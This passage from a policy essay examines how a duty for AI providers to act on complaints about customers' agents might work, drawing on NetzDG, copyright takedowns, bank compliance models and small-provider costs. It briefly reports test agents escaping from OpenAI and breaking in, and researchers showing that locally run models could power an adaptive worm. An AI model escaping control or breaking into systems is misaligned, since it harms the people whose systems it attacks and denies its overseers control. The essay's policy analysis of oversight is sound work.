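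Asking complainants to support their claims can help providers avoid acting on false complaints. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) describes two small experiments in which researchers posted famous essays that were in the public domain and sent false copyright complaints about them. Seven of ten Dutch internet companies removed the essay, as did a British one. An American company instead asked for a formal statement under penalty of perjury. Urban and colleagues propose making senders swear that the substance of their claim is accurate, and making it easier for victims of bogus claims to win damages. An AI provider could similarly require exact times and samples of the traffic. It should reserve penalties for repeated or deliberate falsehoods, since a small company that risks a fine for misreading its own logs may decide not to complain.

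### Suspending innocent customers

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in January 2018, applied to social networks with more than two million users in Germany. After a complaint, they had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours and other illegal posts within seven days, or risk fines of up to €50 million (Tworek and Leerssen, 2019, *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law*). But HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, points out that the law had no penalty for removing too much.

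A provider with the same one-sided duty would have a reason to suspend customers without investigating. Suppose that one complaint in five is justified, and use these invented figures:

- Ignoring a justified complaint costs the complainant $5,000, of which the provider ends up paying 10%.
- Suspending an innocent customer costs that customer $3,000 and the provider $200 in refunded fees.
- Checking a complaint costs the provider $300 and always gives the right answer.

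The table gives the average cost per complaint. In the last two columns, the provider also expects a $10,000 fine for each justified complaint it ignores.

| Response | Cost to everyone, leaving out fines | Provider's cost with no duty | With the fine | With the fine and $500 paid to each customer it wrongly suspends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | $1,000 | $100 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Suspend at once | $2,560 | $160 | $160 | $560 |
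| Check first | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |

With no duty, the provider ignores complaints because that costs it least. The fine makes it suspend everyone, which is even worse for society. If it must also compensate innocent customers, checking becomes its cheapest option. In this example, any compensation above $175 is enough, which is well below the customer's loss. If the harm is serious and continuing, the provider could slow the agent down while checking, which does less damage than suspension if the complaint is false.

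In practice, the three largest platforms in Germany removed between 10.8% and 21.2% of reported content and did not adopt a "take down, ask later" approach, according to Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG*. Heldt's *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (2019) also found no sign in the removal figures of the excessive blocking that critics had feared. But a low removal rate doesn't show that the removed posts were illegal. Leuzinger describes a later study by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, which examined several thousand deleted comments and suggests that platforms delete too much when in doubt.

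NetzDG also seems to have done some good. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) found that posts became less hateful. It also estimated that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for each standard deviation of an area's exposure to the law, and that people used the moderated platforms more. NetzDG is therefore weak evidence that a duty with heavy fines must lead to mass suspensions. The incentive to suspend may still be stronger for an AI provider, because it often can't see the harm and would have to work harder than a social network to check a complaint.

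In Germany, platforms made most of the removals under their own rules rather than criminal law, according to Tworek and Leerssen. An AI provider could likewise suspend a customer under its terms of service, which usually give it wide discretion. The customer would then need a way to challenge the decision itself, whatever reason the provider gave. The German platforms told people about a complaint only after removing the post, so nobody could defend it beforehand.

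Appeals correct some mistakes if people use them. In a French survey that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society summarises, 58% of people whose uploads a platform had blocked challenged the latest decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded, so platforms reversed about a third of these blocks. But in Jon Penney's survey about copyright removals, only 34% of respondents said they would challenge a removal they believed was wrong. A business that loses money each day its agent is offline would probably be more willing to appeal.

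Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a stronger form of appeal in a laboratory experiment. People whose content a platform had removed could pay a deposit to take the case to an independent body. If they won, they got the deposit back and the platform paid the cost. This made platforms less likely to remove everything and increased the number of correct decisions. For AI providers, such a body could also hear from complainants whose reports the provider had rejected, so that the provider would pay for wrongly rejecting a report as well as for wrongly acting on one.

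### Compliance on paper

A provider can also follow the wording of a duty without reducing harm. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, analyse this problem using banks that share information about suspected money laundering. Each bank sees only some of a criminal's transactions, so the banks could catch more criminals together. But most of the benefit of a bank's monitoring and honest reporting goes to others. The bank itself faces more investigations, reveals information to competitors, and annoys honest customers, who may move to a less careful bank.

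Ni and colleagues compare no sharing, voluntary sharing, compulsory sharing, and sharing with rewards for accuracy. If monitoring drives no customers away, any kind of sharing is at least as good as none. If competition is strong enough, voluntary sharing becomes worse than no sharing, because banks understate their suspicions and the shared system learns from bad information. Strong enough competition also makes compulsory sharing worse than sharing with rewards. In simulations, compulsory sharing achieved 56% of the best possible welfare, compared with 54% for no sharing and 87% for the reward scheme.

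Despite the paper's title, these results do not show that a mandate is worse than no sharing at all. The model assumes that a mandate produces fully honest reports, and the losses in the model come from the costs of monitoring and disclosure. Ni and colleagues warn separately that a mandate without the right incentives leads firms to "comply in form but not substance". If so, compulsory sharing might in practice resemble voluntary sharing and could then do harm.

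The case for harm also depends on strong assumptions. Ni and colleagues assume that intense competition makes reports almost useless, and that a system built on such reports detects less than banks would on their own. They say a simpler model supports both assumptions. But in their test on 1.4 million artificial transactions, sharing still helped when they scaled down what each bank reported by a fifth. The banks then missed 19.8% of illicit transactions, compared with 21.9% when each worked alone and 10.4% when they shared honestly.

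Their remedy is to reward a bank once the truth about a transaction comes out. A bank that reported a probability *p* of crime scores 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if there was a crime and 0 if there was not. If the bank believes the probability is 70%, its expected score is 0.79 if it reports 70% and 0.77 if it reports 56%. Its expected score is highest when it reports the probability it believes, and a regulator could lower penalties for banks with higher scores.

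The model partly fits AI providers, because customers may prefer a provider that leaves them alone, while third parties get most of the benefit when it intervenes. But the model requires each firm to be a small part of the shared system, whereas three providers supply most business use of AI models. It also requires that the truth become known regardless of what a firm reports, and often only the provider can confirm which agent caused an incident. The model is more relevant to schemes such as SAFE, in which providers share incidents they discover themselves, than to a duty to answer complaints, where an outsider already knows about the problem.

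A provider can still make complaining difficult. YouTube and Twitter put the NetzDG complaint option next to every post, while Facebook put its form on a separate page that took several clicks to reach. Tworek and Leerssen found that Facebook received less than a hundredth as many complaints as either of the others. Facebook could then truthfully report very few complaints. Heldt concludes that the reports the law required were of little use for judging whether it worked.

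Regulators therefore need to measure results as well as procedures, but some measures create bad incentives. Counting suspensions, for instance, encourages providers to suspend innocent customers. It would be better to send each provider a mix of genuine and false test complaints, then record how quickly it stops the real harm and how often it suspends a harmless agent. A provider could not improve both figures by accepting or rejecting every complaint. Checking procedures is still useful for rare emergencies, because regulators would otherwise have to wait for a disaster to measure results.

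### Privacy and small providers

Ezell and colleagues note that some of the records that help investigators most, such as an agent's written reasoning, can be sensitive. A competitor could file a complaint to try to learn what the retailer's agent was doing, so a duty to respond should not give complainants a right to see logs.

Providers may also respond to a duty by collecting more information about everyone. A provider that now deletes logs after 30 days would hold about six times as many if it had to keep them for six months, and an intruder could steal all of them. Providers might also demand identity documents from every customer, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist researching a violent group. Legislators could limit this by requiring longer storage only after a complaint, and identity checks only for agents that can do serious damage.

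The cost of compliance falls most heavily on small providers. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five full-time staff once holidays are included. At $10,000 a month each, they would cost $50,000 a month. That is a quarter of the income of a provider that earns $200,000 a month, but only 0.005% for one that earns $1 billion. The companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed had similar worries about copyright. Many smaller ones still had people review each notice, and they feared they could not afford the largest companies' automated systems if those became the norm.

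Exempting small providers completely would leave victims of their agents with nobody to contact and could attract the customers that larger providers had removed. Graduated duties are a better compromise. Rules could require every provider to publish a contact, read reports and be able to stop an account, which costs little when complaints are rare. Requirements for deadlines, round-the-clock staff and published statistics could apply only to providers above a certain size. Small providers could also share a night service, as phone companies share a traceback group. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, recommend clear and narrow rules, also to limit the cost of complying.

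Legislators would have to choose a measure of size that reflects the harm a provider's agents can do. NetzDG's threshold was based on the number of users, but a provider with 50 business customers might run millions of agents. New York's RAISE Act uses the computing power and money spent on training a model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that such thresholds cannot account for agents, and would consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. The number of upheld complaints would also be a useful trigger, since it would cover a small provider whose customers caused a lot of trouble.

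### Agents without a provider

A duty on providers cannot reach an agent that a customer runs on their own hardware using a downloadable model. The model's developer has no account to close and may never learn about an incident. In their memo responding to the RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang consider this more urgent than the test agents that escaped from OpenAI. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that models anyone can run locally could power a worm (a program that spreads from one computer to another) that could change its strategy as it spread.

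Matias and Zhang recommend that incident reporting cover the whole supply chain, which could include the companies that build tools for agents and the businesses that use them. They also want to make reporting cheaper, because the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid it. These changes would help officials learn about agents that no provider can see, but somebody would still have to stop those agents. If the retailer ran its price monitor this way on a rented server, the company renting out the server could disconnect it. If the server were in the retailer's own office, the API company could only block the traffic, contact the retailer's internet company or go to court.

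Strict duties could push some customers towards such agents. No one seems to have measured directly how many would move, and the number probably depends on their motives. The retailer has little reason to buy and maintain its own computers just because its provider might ask it to fix a retry loop, but someone planning a fraud has much more reason to leave. The card networks' campaign pushed many illicit sellers to other banks but stopped some, so displacement can be large without being complete.

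A duty to respond can still reduce total harm when some harmful customers move elsewhere. Suppose the duty stops 70 of 100 harmful customers and the other 30 move to models they run themselves. Total harm would rise only if those 30 then did, on average, more than 3.3 times as much damage as before. That could happen if a few of them were very dangerous and their provider's safeguards had been holding them back. The customers who moved would also be harder to trace, and the provider would no longer have records of their activity to show the police.

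If a provider blocks too much, legitimate users may also turn to downloadable models, as Hugging Face did during its investigation. Luta Security, a cybersecurity company, cites this case in arguing that the US government should not respond to the incident by requiring stricter filters on public models. A duty to act on complaints differs from a filter because it applies only after something has gone wrong. But if providers suspended customers on weak evidence, careful businesses would also have a reason to run their own models, and then no provider could act on complaints about their agents.

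Governments could try to close this gap by restricting downloadable models, but they would meet strong opposition. *The Agents are Escaping*, by Free Systems, reports that a large coalition of technology companies defended such models as essential for competition, innovation and cybersecurity in July 2026, the same week that OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in. Restrictions would also take away the kind of tool that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack.

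Customers who leave a strict provider may choose a lax one. This problem is easier to address because a lax provider still has accounts and logs, and still needs paying customers and access to websites. A country can apply its duty to every provider that sells to customers there, wherever the provider is based, and websites can limit traffic from providers that ignore complaints. If only the three largest providers had to respond, they would bear all the cost while their worst customers moved to competitors without that duty.
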